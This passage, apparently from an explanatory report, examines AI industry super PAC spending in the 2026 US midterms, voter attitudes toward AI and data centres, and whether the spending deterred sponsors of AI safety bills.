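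Both networks concentrated on primaries, where advertising can have more effect because fewer people vote and many of them know little about the candidates. Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct AI super PAC spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. He attributes this to public hostility towards the industry.

### Did voters care about AI?

By November, voters seemed to care a lot about AI, though mostly about data centres. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

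HR NEWS noted just before the election that polls did not yet show AI among the issues that decided people's votes. Both findings could be right, because people can say that every issue matters to them but have to choose when asked for their top priority.

A sponsor of an AI safety bill may still benefit from this mood. A voter angry about a data centre might reward anyone with a record of standing up to AI companies, even if the sponsor's bill dealt with biological weapons. But the sponsor's opponent can get the same benefit without sponsoring a bill, by opposing data centres, as Lasher did by promising a pause on construction.

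### Can the money deter sponsors without changing votes?

Spending against Bores could have helped Leading the Future even if it didn't change any votes, as long as other lawmakers thought it had. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the network wanted Congress to believe that "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) also quotes the network's reply that it was "flat wrong" to say it opposed regulation. The network blamed Anthropic and its allies for starting the spending war.

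It is hard to measure how often fear of a super PAC deters lawmakers, because those who drop a bill for that reason will usually give another, and those who never write one don't have to explain why. The most direct evidence on AI is an anonymous claim that the super PAC had "scared" Hochul during the RAISE Act talks, which is weak evidence. Sponsors who spoke publicly were defiant, but they had an obvious interest in sounding that way. Bores said after the midterms that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign".

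Legislators' actions are more informative. Illinois passed its audit law in May 2026, while the ads against Bores were running. By November, nearly five months after Bores lost, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties. If Bores's defeat frightened lawmakers away, the effect was too small to stop the main bills. The July break-ins also gave lawmakers new reasons to act, which may have outweighed some of the fear.

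Candidates who took Leading the Future's money didn't always do what it wanted. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The donations may still have bought access, which is valuable to a group that mostly needs to weaken or delay bills.

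Sherrod Brown is the best evidence that losing to a super PAC can change how a politician behaves. He ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, despite $64 million of crypto spending against him, but the industry still seems to have gained a milder critic. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* reports that he softened his tone during the campaign and said that crypto had "a part, a role, in our economy". He may have changed his mind for other reasons, and he still promised to take on what he called the "crypto/data center crowd".

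Politicians now have reason to fear both the AI industry and its opponents. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost his seat, and has promised to oppose other candidates the AI industry supports. On the industry's side, Leading the Future ended this election with just over $20 million in the bank and plans to spend again in 2028.

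State legislators, who have sponsored nearly all the AI safety bills that became law, may be easier to intimidate than members of Congress. Their campaigns usually cost far less, so a sum that would be minor in a U.S. Senate race could dominate a statehouse race. Meta has funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and Meta and Google are backing another that focuses on California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A state senator considering sponsoring an audit bill is unlikely to attract the $19 million in support that Bores did.
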